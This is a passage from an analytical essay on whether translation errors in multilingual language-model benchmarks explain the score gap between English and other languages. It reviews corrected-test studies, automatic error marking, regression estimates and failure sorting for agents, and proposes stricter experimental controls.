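The team also changed the English test, which makes scores from before and after the corrections harder to compare. They say they added no mathematical information but concede that the new wording may have changed the difficulty, and they advise caution in comparing new scores with old ones. GPT-5's French score is 1.2 points below its score on the new English questions but 0.8 points above its score on the old ones, so its two English scores differ more from each other than either does from its French score.

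Rewording ambiguous questions may also have removed a gap that translation didn't cause. Suppose a model has memorised the official answer to an ambiguous English question, but the French version wasn't in its training data. It gives the official answer in English and the other defensible answer in French, even though the translation is faithful. Once the team clarifies both versions, the model gets both right, which closes a gap that came from its training data.

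Peter and colleagues address the worry that the English problems leaked into training more than the translations did. They reply that correcting the test closed so much of the gap that data quality must be a major factor either way. This is fair if "data quality" includes ambiguous English questions, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap was due to translators.

### Too little room for a gap

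Under the one-parameter formula given earlier, a weakness in a language lowers a model's score only slightly when the model gets nearly everything right. If all the items are equally hard, a model that is one logit weaker in French than in English and scores 99.6% in English will score about 98.9% in French, a gap of 0.7 points. On a harder test where it scores 60% in English, the same weakness would lower its French score to about 36%.

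GPT-5's remaining French gap of 1.2 points amounts to three questions, which could easily be chance but would also fit a weakness in French of more than one logit. The team accept this. They describe MGSM as saturated and say that tests with more headroom might still show large differences between languages.

More languages would show them too. Xu and colleagues tested models on 248 of the original MGSM problems and their African counterparts, then on versions with new numbers, which a model can't answer from memory. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored as follows:

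| Language | Original numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Swahili | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Twi | 77.8% | 70.6% |

The Swahili gap grew from 0.4 points to 1.4, and the Twi gap from 20.2 to 23.8. Mistranslated items may account for part of the Twi gap, but not for all of the differences between models. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the original Twi problems, 31 points below Gemini on the same text.

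The MGSM repair procedure would not work well in Twi. It uses models to find the bad items, and Peter and colleagues note that these models must already do reasonably well. If most models fail a third of the items because they barely know the language, failure by a majority of models is weak evidence of a translation error.

So we can conclude that the gap mostly disappears for strong models on easy arithmetic in the ten languages of MGSM, but we can't generalize this to multilingual ability as a whole.

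### A stricter experiment

Most of these objections have the same remedy, which is to finish the corrections before looking at any model's answers. A stricter version of the experiment would go like this:

1. Correct the English questions first, then leave them alone.
2. Have native speakers solve every translated item and compare their answers with the key, without knowing which items models fail.
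3. Correct only the words that are wrong, and freeze the new version.
4. Retranslate a random sample of the unflagged items, using the same translators or the same program.
5. Run each model several times on the old and new versions, with one scorer, and include models that nobody used in preparing the test.

The fourth step is a control, which retests the model on sound items that have only been reworded. If scores rise on these items too, some of the gain on the faulty items comes from the new wording rather than from the correction.

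This control needs care because models already pass most unflagged items. Suppose reviewers flag 30 items, and after correction a model solves 26 of them instead of 12, a gain of 14. On 60 retranslated control items, it goes from 55 to 57. Per item, the gain from fresh wording is 2 in 60, equivalent to one of the 30 flagged items, which leaves 13 of the 14 to attribute to the corrections. Per failure, the gain is two of the five control items the model had failed. At that rate, fresh wording would account for about seven of the 18 flagged items it had failed, leaving only about seven to attribute to the corrections.

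A second control would show which figure is closer. For each flagged item, a translator could write a new version that keeps the suspected fault. In the German glasses problem, this would mean rephrasing everything except "each additional glass". If models still answered $50, that phrase would be the cause of the answer.

No published study does all of this. Several have used parts of it, and the earliest has the least protection against luck.

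### Spanish MMLU in 2024

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous subjects. The model answered them in English, in a Spanish translation by Microsoft's Azure Translator, and in another by ChatGPT. Two experts then examined the questions that GPT-4 had got right in English and wrong in Spanish. They corrected the faulty ones, and the team ran those again. These are the totals for the three subjects:

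| | Azure | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English, wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| Faulty translation | 59 | 25 |
| Right after correction | 34 | 16 |

Correction therefore recovered 49% of the Azure failures and 28% of the ChatGPT ones. The share varied by subject, from 10% for ChatGPT's philosophy questions to 64% for Azure's miscellaneous ones.

Some of the translation errors are obvious. Azure translated the painter John Constable's name as "Juan Alguacil", using a Spanish word for a kind of constable, but left the other three painters' names unchanged. Other errors may be impossible to fix. "American multiplication table" was once an expression for the rapid growth of the US population, and a literal Spanish translation makes no sense.

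The experts found a fault in 59 of the 69 Azure questions, but 25 of those 59 were still answered incorrectly after correction. Anyone relying on the expert review alone would have blamed the translation for 86% of the failures instead of 49%.

Even the 49% is probably too high, because the team reran only failures. GPT-4 also got 21 questions wrong in English and right in the Azure version, and nobody examined those. Some of these translations may have helped, but many of the 21 are probably due to chance, which should produce about as many questions that are right in English and wrong in Spanish. If so, perhaps 20 of the 69 failures were due to chance and might have disappeared on a second run of the same Spanish text. Plaza and colleagues acknowledge that randomness may explain some of the recoveries, and that their method misses translation errors in questions GPT-4 still answered correctly.

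### Whole tests translated afresh

Translating every item again, whatever the models scored, avoids selecting failures. Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*, did this for the 1,172 hard science questions of ARC-Challenge in Finnish. They compared a DeepL version with a new one from a professional translation company. (The company's first delivery was so poor that they sent the whole thing back for revision.)

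All seven models they tested scored higher on the human translation, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. They considered the scores fairly close and concluded that machine translation was sufficient for comparing Finnish models on short multiple-choice questions. It was sufficient for ranking models by size, but their own figures suggest it wasn't for measuring the gap between English and Finnish. The table covers the four models trained on both languages, all of them small and old by current standards.

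| Model | English | Human Finnish | DeepL Finnish | Gap, human (points) | Gap, DeepL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 46.2% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Poro 34B Chat | 48.5% | 39.7% | 39.1% | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Viking 13B | 40.2% | 38.7% | 32.9% | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Viking 7B | 36.6% | 36.3% | 32.6% | 0.3 | 4.0 |

The human translation removed nearly all of the gap for the two Viking models, about half for Poro, and almost none for Poro's chat version. The same corrected items can therefore affect closely related models very differently. The chat version scored higher than the original Poro on DeepL's translation but lower on the human one. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues suggest that chat training, which used machine-translated Finnish in Poro's case, may bias a model towards the style of machine translation.

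Wording is especially important here because the program chooses the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, instead of asking the model for an answer. A better translation can lower a score by requiring better Finnish. In a question about chameleons, for example, DeepL translated "hunt for food" with *metsästää*, the verb for human hunters, while the translator used *saalistaa*, the correct verb for predators. Poro's chat version chose the right option only in DeepL's translation, perhaps because *metsästää* is more common.

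There is also evidence that people can solve the items translated into Estonian. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) describes a human translation of all 1,767 test items of WinoGrande, a test in which the reader decides which of two nouns fills a blank. The translators corrected 89 items that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct in English. Two other people then solved the whole Estonian test and scored 95% and 92%, close to the 94% reported for people on the English original.

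Models scored slightly lower on this version than in English, and notably lower on translations by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Part of that difference comes from the 89 corrections, which the machine versions lack. But up to 15.2% of the items that the translators had neither corrected nor localised lost their original meaning in machine translation, and models on average did worse on those. A longer prompt with warnings about the particular difficulties of Estonian helped only a little.

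The GAIA audit by Kim and colleagues didn't select tasks by model results either, and it also raised every score, though it changed some settings as well as correcting errors. These studies make it unlikely that the MGSM gains came only from selecting items that models had failed.

### When a higher score isn't a better translation

*Recovered in Translation* replaces the human translator with a language model, which writes several translations of each question together with its answer options. The model then either merges these translations into one, or ranks them over several rounds, with their order changed each time, and corrects the top-ranked one. The researchers used this method to retranslate four tests into as many as eight Eastern and Southern European languages. They then gave the old and new versions to four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

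Average scores rose by 3.42 points on WinoGrande, 2.35 on ARC, 1.63 on HellaSwag and 0.94 on MMLU. The researchers treat these gains as further evidence that their translations are better, but this evidence is weak because a good translation should sometimes lower scores. In an old Ukrainian WinoGrande item, the verb's ending revealed whether the bed or the blanket had no wine stain. The new version prints all the possible endings, which removes the clue. On the whole Ukrainian test, Gemma 3 12B dropped 3.9 points, while the other three models gained between 2.3 and 5.5. The scores alone can't show whether Gemma had been using such clues.

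The Bulgarian results cast doubt on the same inference, that higher scores mean better translation. The researchers compared the pipeline's translations with an older Bulgarian version that professional translators had helped make. All four models scored higher on the older version of WinoGrande, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and three of the four did so on MMLU. On HellaSwag and ARC, all four scored higher on the pipeline's version. By that reasoning, the professionals translated two tests better than the pipeline and two worse, which is possible but not very convincing. The researchers concede that some languages and tests still need human translators.

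A separate comparison avoids this circularity. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the new Ukrainian translation of MMLU with the one in Global MMLU, and preferred the new one for 62% of the questions and the old one for 14%. Yet the four models' Ukrainian MMLU scores rose by only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Most of the improvements the judge noticed evidently didn't change the models' answers.

### Dropping questions instead of correcting them

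Some questions cannot be repaired, for instance because they refer to a missing picture. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) removed such items rather than rewriting them. Native speakers reviewed the French and Telugu parts of INCLUDE without using any model's answers. They kept 327 of 419 French questions and 286 of 548 Telugu ones, and the team compared ten models' scores before and after the removals.

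All ten models improved, by 3.0% to 9.2% in French and by 0.5% to 9.5% in Telugu. INCLUDE isn't a translated test, so these gains show how much ordinary faults in the questions can lower scores. The most common problems in French were questions with several valid answers and questions that assumed the reader was in France. In Telugu, 201 questions contained English text.

Dropping questions, unlike correcting them, may leave an easier test. GPT-4o scored 88% on the French questions that remained and must have scored only about 50% on the 92 that were dropped. It could have scored that low because the dropped questions were unanswerable or because they were difficult.

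The reviewers also used different rules for the two languages, dropping a French question only if both reviewers objected but a Telugu question if either did. After the tests were cleaned, GPT-4o gained 9.2% in French and 3.2% in Telugu, which widened the gap between its two scores.

The team repeated the exercise with 500 Telugu questions from another exam collection, MILU, and kept 385. Scores changed less this time, from a loss of 1.7% to a gain of 4.4%. The four models whose scores fell all scored between 26% and 33%, which is not far above guessing if the questions have four options. A model that is mostly guessing gains little from a better question. In both collections most models kept their places in the ranking, which agrees with an estimate by Thellmann and colleagues that translation errors mainly shift absolute scores.

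## Marking translation errors and estimating their cost

Correcting a test and running it again requires skilled readers in every language. In a less laborious method, a person or a program marks the translation's errors without correcting them, and researchers then calculate how much more often models fail on the marked items. Because a language model can do the marking, the method can cover a suite as large as EU20. However, it shows only that translation errors and model failures are correlated, and it relies on marks that even professionals often disagree about.

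### Highlighting the faulty words

In the most common scheme, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator compares a translation with its source, highlights each faulty span of text, and assigns it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard penalties of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation.

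In the German MGSM problem about glasses, an annotator should highlight *jedes weitere Glas* as a major mistranslation, for a penalty of 5. A translation with six clumsy but harmless phrases gets a penalty of 6, so it counts as worse even though its answer key is still right. A major error can also leave the answer unchanged, as when the Estonian translation of another item changed the meaning by turning Santa's elves into ghosts.

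To measure how well two sets of marks agree, researchers usually use F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a marker's spans that match the reference marks, and recall is the share of the reference marks that the marker found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a professional marks ten errors and a program marks six, four of which match the professional's, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/10 and F1 is 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

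Professionals often disagree about where a translation has errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that professionals marked in German and English translations, counting two marked spans as a match if they shared at least one character. F1 was 0.51 between professionals, and between 0.39 and 0.44 when one of four language models replaced a professional. For identifying passages with no errors, F1 between professionals was only 0.10. The passages were long, and almost any reader can find some small flaw in a long passage.

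One reason for the disagreement is that annotators overlook errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to review their own earlier marks. The translators added marks for 30% more errors in Chinese-to-English translations and 41% more in English-to-German translations.

Models have particular trouble marking omissions, such as the "not" missing from the German problem about girl scouts. In the comparison by Almaghout and colleagues, F1 for omissions was 0.36 between professionals and 0.06 to 0.30 for the models. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People gave these zero, as the instructions required, but the models gave them high scores.

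### Scoring without a reference translation

Quality estimation scores a whole translation using a model trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. The model reads the source and the translation, and doesn't need a reference (a trusted human translation to compare with). One such model, xCOMET-XXL, gives a score from 0 to 1 and can also mark the spans that contain errors.

In their 2026 audit of EU20, Thellmann and colleagues first used scripts to check for structural damage, which can be detected without knowledge of any of the languages. Of HellaSwag's 10,042 English items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL handled sentence fragments poorly. In MMLU, 678 of the 280,840 translated items had missing content.

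The team then scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL and had three language models mark errors in them. They called an item clean if at least two of the three models marked no errors. The lengths and scores below are medians, and each range runs from the language with the lowest value to the language with the highest.

| Test | Words per item | xCOMET-XXL score | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
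| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

The share of clean items falls steadily as items get longer, partly because longer items have more words that could be wrong. If one word in a hundred is wrong, a 40-word item has a 33% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), and a 90-word item has a 60% chance.

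But estimators also penalise length itself. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive passages of professionally corrected translations, which they treated as free of errors, into longer texts. All six estimators they tested gave the longer texts lower scores in all ten languages. Going from one passage to five lowered scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100, on a scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4. They did not run this test on xCOMET-XXL, but scores from a related estimator, CometKiwi, fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points. A bias of that size could explain only a small part of HellaSwag's low scores, which are more than 30 points below ARC's.

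Estimators may also be biased towards the style of machine translation. In all five languages the audit compared, EU20's unedited DeepL version of MMLU scored higher than the human-edited version in Global MMLU. In Romanian, for example, the median scores were 0.93 and 0.88. The DeepL translations may simply be better than the edited Google ones, but Thellmann and colleagues think differences in phrasing contributed. They recommend using automatic scores to decide where human review is most needed. This is reasonable, because reviewers can still use a biased score to prioritise HellaSwag over ARC.

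### How well models agree with professionals

In a second study of EU20, published in May 2026, Thellmann and colleagues compared translation errors marked automatically with those marked by professionals. They drew 25 items in each of nine languages, 225 in all, from the five tests. One professional translator or linguist per language marked the errors and wrote a corrected version. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL then marked the same items. Two marked spans counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one.

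GPT-5.2 did best, with an average F1 of 0.55. About three quarters of its marks matched a professional's, but it found only 44% of the errors the professionals marked. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28. It marked about seven short spans per item, and only about a quarter of them matched. Mistral Large scored 0.23, GPT-4o mini 0.15 and Llama 4 0.13. The audit used these last three models to mark errors, so its counts of clean items depend on weak markers, though taking a majority vote may have helped.

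The score of 0.55 is hard to interpret because only one professional marked errors in each language, so we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian, perhaps only because the two professionals marked errors differently.

The team also tested the three weaker models on translations with one known error, so the right answer was clear. For accuracy errors, F1 was between 0.10 and 0.34 when a mark had to cover exactly the right words. It rose to between 0.31 and 0.60 when the mark could extend up to three tokens (words or parts of words) too far on either side, so much of the disagreement was about where an error begins and ends. Even with this allowance, the best of the three, Mistral Large, missed 29% of the errors.

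Models can also mark too many errors. In *PISA-BENCH*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to translate 122 illustrated PISA questions into five languages and then to mark errors in its own translations. It marked 25 critical or major errors in the Chinese version. At that rate, a random sample of 50 questions should contain about ten such errors, but a native speaker who read 50 questions found only six errors, all minor. The native speaker may have missed some, as reviewers of other tests have, but probably not ten serious ones.

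To estimate the cost of errors, Thellmann and colleagues needed only a yes or no for each item: does it contain any error? On this question GPT-5.2's F1 against the professionals was 0.95, which looks reassuring. But the professionals marked an average of six errors per item, so nearly every item may have had at least one. If 90% did, a program that flagged every item without reading it would also score

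2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.95.

The five automatic markers hardly agreed with one another on this question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.037 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Machine translation specialists have begun to work on the problem directly. The evaluation campaign at EMNLP (2026) introduced a task on detecting error-free segments.

### Predicting failures from marked errors

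The second half of the May 2026 study covers 651 item-language pairs from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, where each pair is one item in one language. Eight open models with about 6 to 111 billion parameters answered the items in English and in translation, giving 4,993 answers to translated items. The team left out HellaSwag because its wrong endings are deliberately odd, and a marker could mistake them for faults in the English.

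They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. Here the outcome is whether a model answers a translated item correctly:

P(correct) = σ(β₁*T* + β₂*S* + β₃*E* + language + test + model),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same formula that item response theory uses. The terms are as follows:

- *T* is 1 if the marker found at least one error in the translation, and 0 otherwise.
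- *S* is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a fault in the English source, such as a contradiction or a typing error.
- *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly.
- Language, test and model are constants, one for each language, each test and each of the eight models. They allow for the fact that some languages and tests are harder and some models weaker.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the weights that the regression estimates from the data.

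When GPT-5.2 marked the translation errors, β₁ was −0.41, which lowers a 50% chance of success to 40% and a 90% chance to 86%. The team also calculated each answer's predicted probability of success with and without a translation error. On average, an error lowered it by 6.76 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 10.6.

They repeated the analysis with each marker, first on all the answers and then only on items that the model had solved in English:

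| Marker | F1 against professionals | Loss, all items (points) | Loss, items solved in English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 10.7 |

When the four language models marked the errors, the estimated loss from a translation error was 6 to 8 points on all items and 6 to 11 points on items solved in English, and every interval excluded zero. Faults in the English source were associated with a smaller loss, about 3.5 points on all items, which could be due to chance. Leaving *S* out of the equation changed the estimated loss from a translation error by less than a point.

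### From one item to the whole test

GPT-5.2 found an error in the translation behind 63% of the answers. Multiplying that share by the average loss gives the cost to the whole score:

0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points.

Thellmann and colleagues offer this as a readable approximation. If the 63% figure is right, the interval for the loss per item gives a range of about 2.0 to 6.7 points.

Based on the counts in the paper's appendix, the models answered 73.0% of the items correctly in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. An overall loss of 4.3 points would be about 30% of that gap.

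The paper also gives a lower estimate. To study rankings, the team used the regression to predict each model's score if no translation contained an error. With GPT-5.2's marks, the predicted gains were 2.0 to 2.5 points, about a sixth of the gap, and their intervals included zero. The two calculations estimate nearly the same quantity and should roughly agree, but they don't, and the paper doesn't explain why.

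Either way, most of the gap remains. Some of it must come from the models' weakness in the other languages, but some may still come from the translations, because *T* misses errors that the marker overlooked and correct wording that models handle poorly. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reports that accuracy fell 4.1 points below English on human translations and only 0.6 points on a language model's translations. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different tasks and languages, but human translators are unlikely to have made about seven times as many errors, so errors alone probably don't explain the difference.

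The estimate also belongs to these eight models. The cost could be higher or lower for the best current ones, which are much stronger.

### Other reasons why marked items fail

The corrected versions of MGSM and GAIA showed that translation errors cause some failures, but it is unclear how many. Thellmann and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the true effect could differ from their estimate for at least three reasons.

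First, long or difficult items may have both more translation errors and more model failures. The regression controls for difficulty mainly through *E*, which records a single answer to the English version. A model can answer both an easy item and a hard one correctly in English and still be much more likely to fail the hard one in translation.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a test's items are short and easy, with 40 words each, and half are long and hard, with 90. A model solves 95% of the easy items in English and 70% of the hard ones. Every item is one logit harder for it in the target language, so there it solves 87% and 46%. One word in a hundred is mistranslated, but none of these errors affects an answer. A perfect marker would flag 33% of the short items and 60% of the long ones. Among the items the model solved in English, the model would get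 64% of the flagged translations right and 75% of the others. The regression would estimate that an error lowers accuracy by about 11 points, when the true effect is zero.

Length and difficulty rarely match so closely, and the constant for each test removes differences between tests, such as ARC and GSM8K, but not within them. The MMLU items that the professionals marked ranged from 62 to 402 tokens. Sapenov and Savelka found that accuracy on PISA questions depended more on their official difficulty level than on whether the translation was human or automatic.

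EU20 allows a better comparison because every item exists in 20 languages. If the Danish version of an item has an error and the Swedish version doesn't, researchers can compare a model's results on the two versions, which keeps length and difficulty nearly constant. The published regression doesn't make this comparison because it has no term for the individual item.

The second problem is imperfect marking. Random mistakes make the estimated cost too small. Suppose half of the items are faulty and each fault costs 10 points. If a marker flags 80% of the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones, then 80% of the flagged items are faulty, compared with 20% of the rest. The difference in scores would be

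10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

Llama 4 gave the largest estimate, although it agreed least with the professionals. If the marks were merely noisy, the worst markers should give the smallest estimates. Llama 4's result could be due to chance, because its interval is wide, from 2.7 to 12.5 points. Llama 4 also marked the fewest errors, and these may have been the most serious.

Another possible explanation is that the marks partly reflect how difficult the items are. The team noticed that the three weaker language models sometimes marked answer options as mistranslated when the translation was plausible. If a marker tends to do this with unfamiliar technical terms, it will flag the same items that other language models fail, and the estimate will be too large. Mistakes in marking can therefore make the estimate too large or too small, and the results can't show which effect is stronger.

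The third problem affects the larger estimates, which cover only items that a model solved in English. This restriction is reasonable because a translation error can do little harm to an item the model would have failed anyway, but it also selects lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 65% of the answers in a four-option test and guesses the rest. It will get 74% right in English, and about 12% of those correct answers will be guesses. It will miss three quarters of the guessed items in translation, however good the translation is. The restriction also keeps answers that the model memorised in English and may not recall in another language. Both kinds of item widen the score gap, but they inflate the estimated effect of translation errors only if they are marked more often than other items. This is likely for the guesses, because models guess on hard items.

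### Why the rankings hardly moved

When Thellmann and colleagues removed the predicted effect of translation errors, the eight models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.999 (1 means an identical order). They conclude that errors lower all the scores by a similar amount and seldom change which model is ahead.

However, the equation makes this result almost inevitable. It has a single weight, β₁, for all eight models, so an error lowers every model's predicted chances in the same way. The models also answered nearly the same items, with nearly the same errors. Removing the errors therefore raises all the predicted scores by similar amounts, ranging from 3.6 to 4.6 points with Mistral Large's marks. Testing whether errors affect some models more than others would require estimating a separate β₁ for each model and comparing the values.

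Experiments that changed the translations give better but mixed evidence. Correcting the German MGSM raised all the models' scores by similar amounts, but replacing DeepL's Finnish translation with a human one helped some models far more than others.

If the rankings are stable, a developer can use an uncorrected test to choose between two models that are ten points apart in Latvian. Using it to choose between models one point apart would be risky, because translation errors could affect one model's score slightly more than the other's and reverse the order.

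Stable rankings also don't help decide whether a score of 80% in Latvian is good enough for a product, or whether a model is worse at Latvian than at German. Both depend on the scores themselves, and the number of translation errors varies by language. In the audit, GSM8K had between 170 and 347 accuracy errors per 1,000 items, depending on the language. With accuracy about 7 points lower on faulty items, the language with the most errors would score 1.2 points below the one with the fewest, even if a model knew both equally well.

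## Sorting failures one by one

To find out why a model failed a particular item, someone has to examine the failure and assign it a cause, because a regression over thousands of answers can't show this. Examining failures individually works best for agents, since a failed agent leaves a record of every search and action, while a wrong multiple-choice answer may be a single letter.

The record of a failure is easier to interpret if the same agent completed the same task in English. A reviewer can then find where the two runs diverge and check the wording of the translated task at that point. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) derives its list of planning errors from 80 such pairs of runs. The largest study of this kind is part of OmnilingualGAIA2, the phone-based agent test that Meta released in August 2026.

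### Seven agents in ten languages

Caciolai and colleagues used Google's open model Gemma 4 31B to translate 640 tasks, 160 for each of four skills: execution, search, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. They also tried having a second model review the translations, but dropped that step because it changed fewer than 9% of the text fields, mostly in style, and brought no measurable improvement.

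Each agent attempted each task three times in each language. The main score counts a task as solved if any of the three runs passes.

| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
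| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

The gap widens as scoring gets stricter. Claude's gap is 9.1 points if one pass in three runs is enough, 14.0 points for a single run and 17.5 points if all three runs must pass. So in other languages, Claude often finds the solution within three runs but is less reliable.

### Five causes, checked in order

The team sorted only Claude's failures. For each one, a language model read the scorer's verdict, the agent's actions and reasoning and, where available, the judging model's explanation. It compared them with a successful English run, then went down this list and stopped at the first cause that fitted:

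1. Infrastructure: the run crashed or left nothing to score.
2. Translation defect: the translated task, phone data or answer key set the agent up to fail.
3. Scoring fault: the agent did what it should have done, but the scorer rejected it.
4. Agent failure: the translation was faithful and the agent still went wrong.
5. Inconclusive: several causes are plausible, or the deciding evidence is missing.

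The team excluded the 8.5% of runs that crashed. The crashes were unevenly spread because one slow-starting server could ruin most of a language's runs for one skill. Counting them as agent failures would have made some languages look harder than they were.

### Failing every time and failing sometimes

A mistranslated calendar entry will usually break a task on every attempt, while a careless agent may slip only once in three. Caciolai and colleagues therefore took the tasks that Claude could solve in English and sorted two groups separately:

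| Result in translation | Translation | Scoring | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Sometimes solved | 12% | 13% | 75% |

Someone who studied only the tasks that Claude passed every time in English and never in translation would blame the translations for most failures. Those tasks are a natural choice because they show the effect of language most clearly, but mixed results are more common, and in those the agent is usually at fault.

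The published counts show roughly how the two groups combine. The unit is a pair, meaning one task in one language. Claude passed every English run in 3,615 pairs. It never solved the translation in 435 of these and solved it only some of the time in 981. With three runs each, the 435 pairs contain about 1,305 failed runs. The 981 pairs have one or two failures each, so they contain perhaps 1,470. That gives weights of about 47% and 53%, and translation's share of all the failures is

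0.47 × 59% + 0.53 × 12% ≈ 34%.

The same calculation for agent failure gives about 55%. Using exact counts for each language, the team attributed 55.4% to agent failure (95% interval 50.3 to 60.7), 34.5% to translation defects (29.5 to 39.1) and 10.1% to scoring faults (7.1 to 13.5).

The results for single languages are much less certain, since each rests on about 15 tasks. The agent's share ranges from 40% in Italian to 77% in Turkish. (The paper's text names Portuguese and Spanish as the languages where it is smallest, but its table gives them 68% and 63%.)

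### Slips that would also happen in English

These percentages are shares of the failures in other languages on tasks that Claude had solved in English. Caciolai and colleagues describe them as shares of the gap between English and the other languages, but some of those failures are unrelated to language.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task in either language. It will pass all three English runs 73% of the time (0.9³) and fail at least one of the three translated runs 27% of the time. When it passes every English run but fails a translated one, the sorter will find a faithful translation and an agent error, and will add the failure to the gap, even though the agent is equally good in both languages. The Spanish MMLU study had a similar problem with chance.

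Claude's results suggest that the effect is substantial. Claude did worse in translation than in English in 1,798 of the pairs and better in 720. If its chance of success varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, a common way to model probabilities, its English scores imply that it would fail a fourth English run roughly 5% of the time on tasks it had passed in the first three. In translation, it fails such tasks about 26% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the sorted failures would probably have happened in English too.

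If all of those have the agent label, then without them about 44% of the gap comes from the agent and about 43% from translation. This estimate is crude, but the team could measure the shares by running the English tasks three more times and sorting those failures in the same way.

*WorldBench* (2026), another multilingual agent test, sorts 400 failed runs into six patterns and reports each pattern's share in English and in other languages. The most common error, editing a file whose name resembles the right one, made up 27.1% of failures in English and 22.8% in other languages. Only "locale mismatch" differed much, rising from 6.8% in English to 21.4% in other languages. Agents evidently make many of the same errors in other languages as in English.

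### Are only 6.4% of the tasks spoiled?

Caciolai and colleagues also estimated how many of the 6,056 pairs had become unsolvable through translation. They treated the 74.5% that Claude solved at least once as free of translation defects, then examined samples of the rest:

| Result in English | Pairs never solved in translation | Share with a translation defect |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 435 | 59% |
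| Solved sometimes | 382 | 16% |
| Never solved | 728 | 10% |

The tasks in the last row have no successful run to use as a guide, so there the team compared the translated text directly with the English. The total is

0.59 × 435 + 0.16 × 382 + 0.10 × 728 ≈ 390 pairs, or 6.4% of 6,056.

They conclude that translation contaminates only a small part of the test and that the gap mainly reflects the model's ability.

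The calculation assumes that a task solved even once has a sound translation. The paper's examples contradict this, since Claude passed the Indonesian "titles" task, and once the Spanish "cab to" task, despite the faulty wording. The paper also contradicts the assumption by attributing 12% of the failures on sometimes-solved tasks to translation. Those make up nearly a fifth of all the failures it attributes to translation (0.53 × 12 / 34.5), and the 6.4% figure leaves them all out.

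Ambiguity is the kind of fault most likely to escape. An agent that meets an ambiguous instruction may guess the intended reading in one run and the other reading in the next. Suppose it passes a sound version of a task 90% of the time, and an ambiguous translation leads it to guess wrong in half its runs. Its success rate drops to 45%, but the chance that at least one of three runs passes is still

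1 − 0.55³ ≈ 83%.

So five out of six such tasks would count as sound under the premise. If a tenth of a test's tasks were ambiguous in this way, the single-run score would fall by 4.5 points, about a third of Claude's 14-point gap on that measure. The audit could detect the ambiguity in at most 1.7% of the test's tasks.

The 6.4% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many tasks translation made almost impossible, but it underestimates how many translation damaged. Applying the 12% rate to the 981 pairs that Claude always solved in English but only sometimes in translation would add about 118 damaged pairs and bring the total to 8.4%. The audit didn't sample another 882 pairs that had mixed results in translation and that Claude didn't reliably solve in English.

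Even 6.4% isn't small compared with the gap it is supposed to explain. Claude solved 82.7% of these 6,056 pairs at least once in English and 74.5% in translation, a gap of 8.2 points. The defects in the first two rows of the table affect about 318 pairs, or 5.2 points. If repairing them made all of those tasks solvable, well over half the gap on the main score would close.

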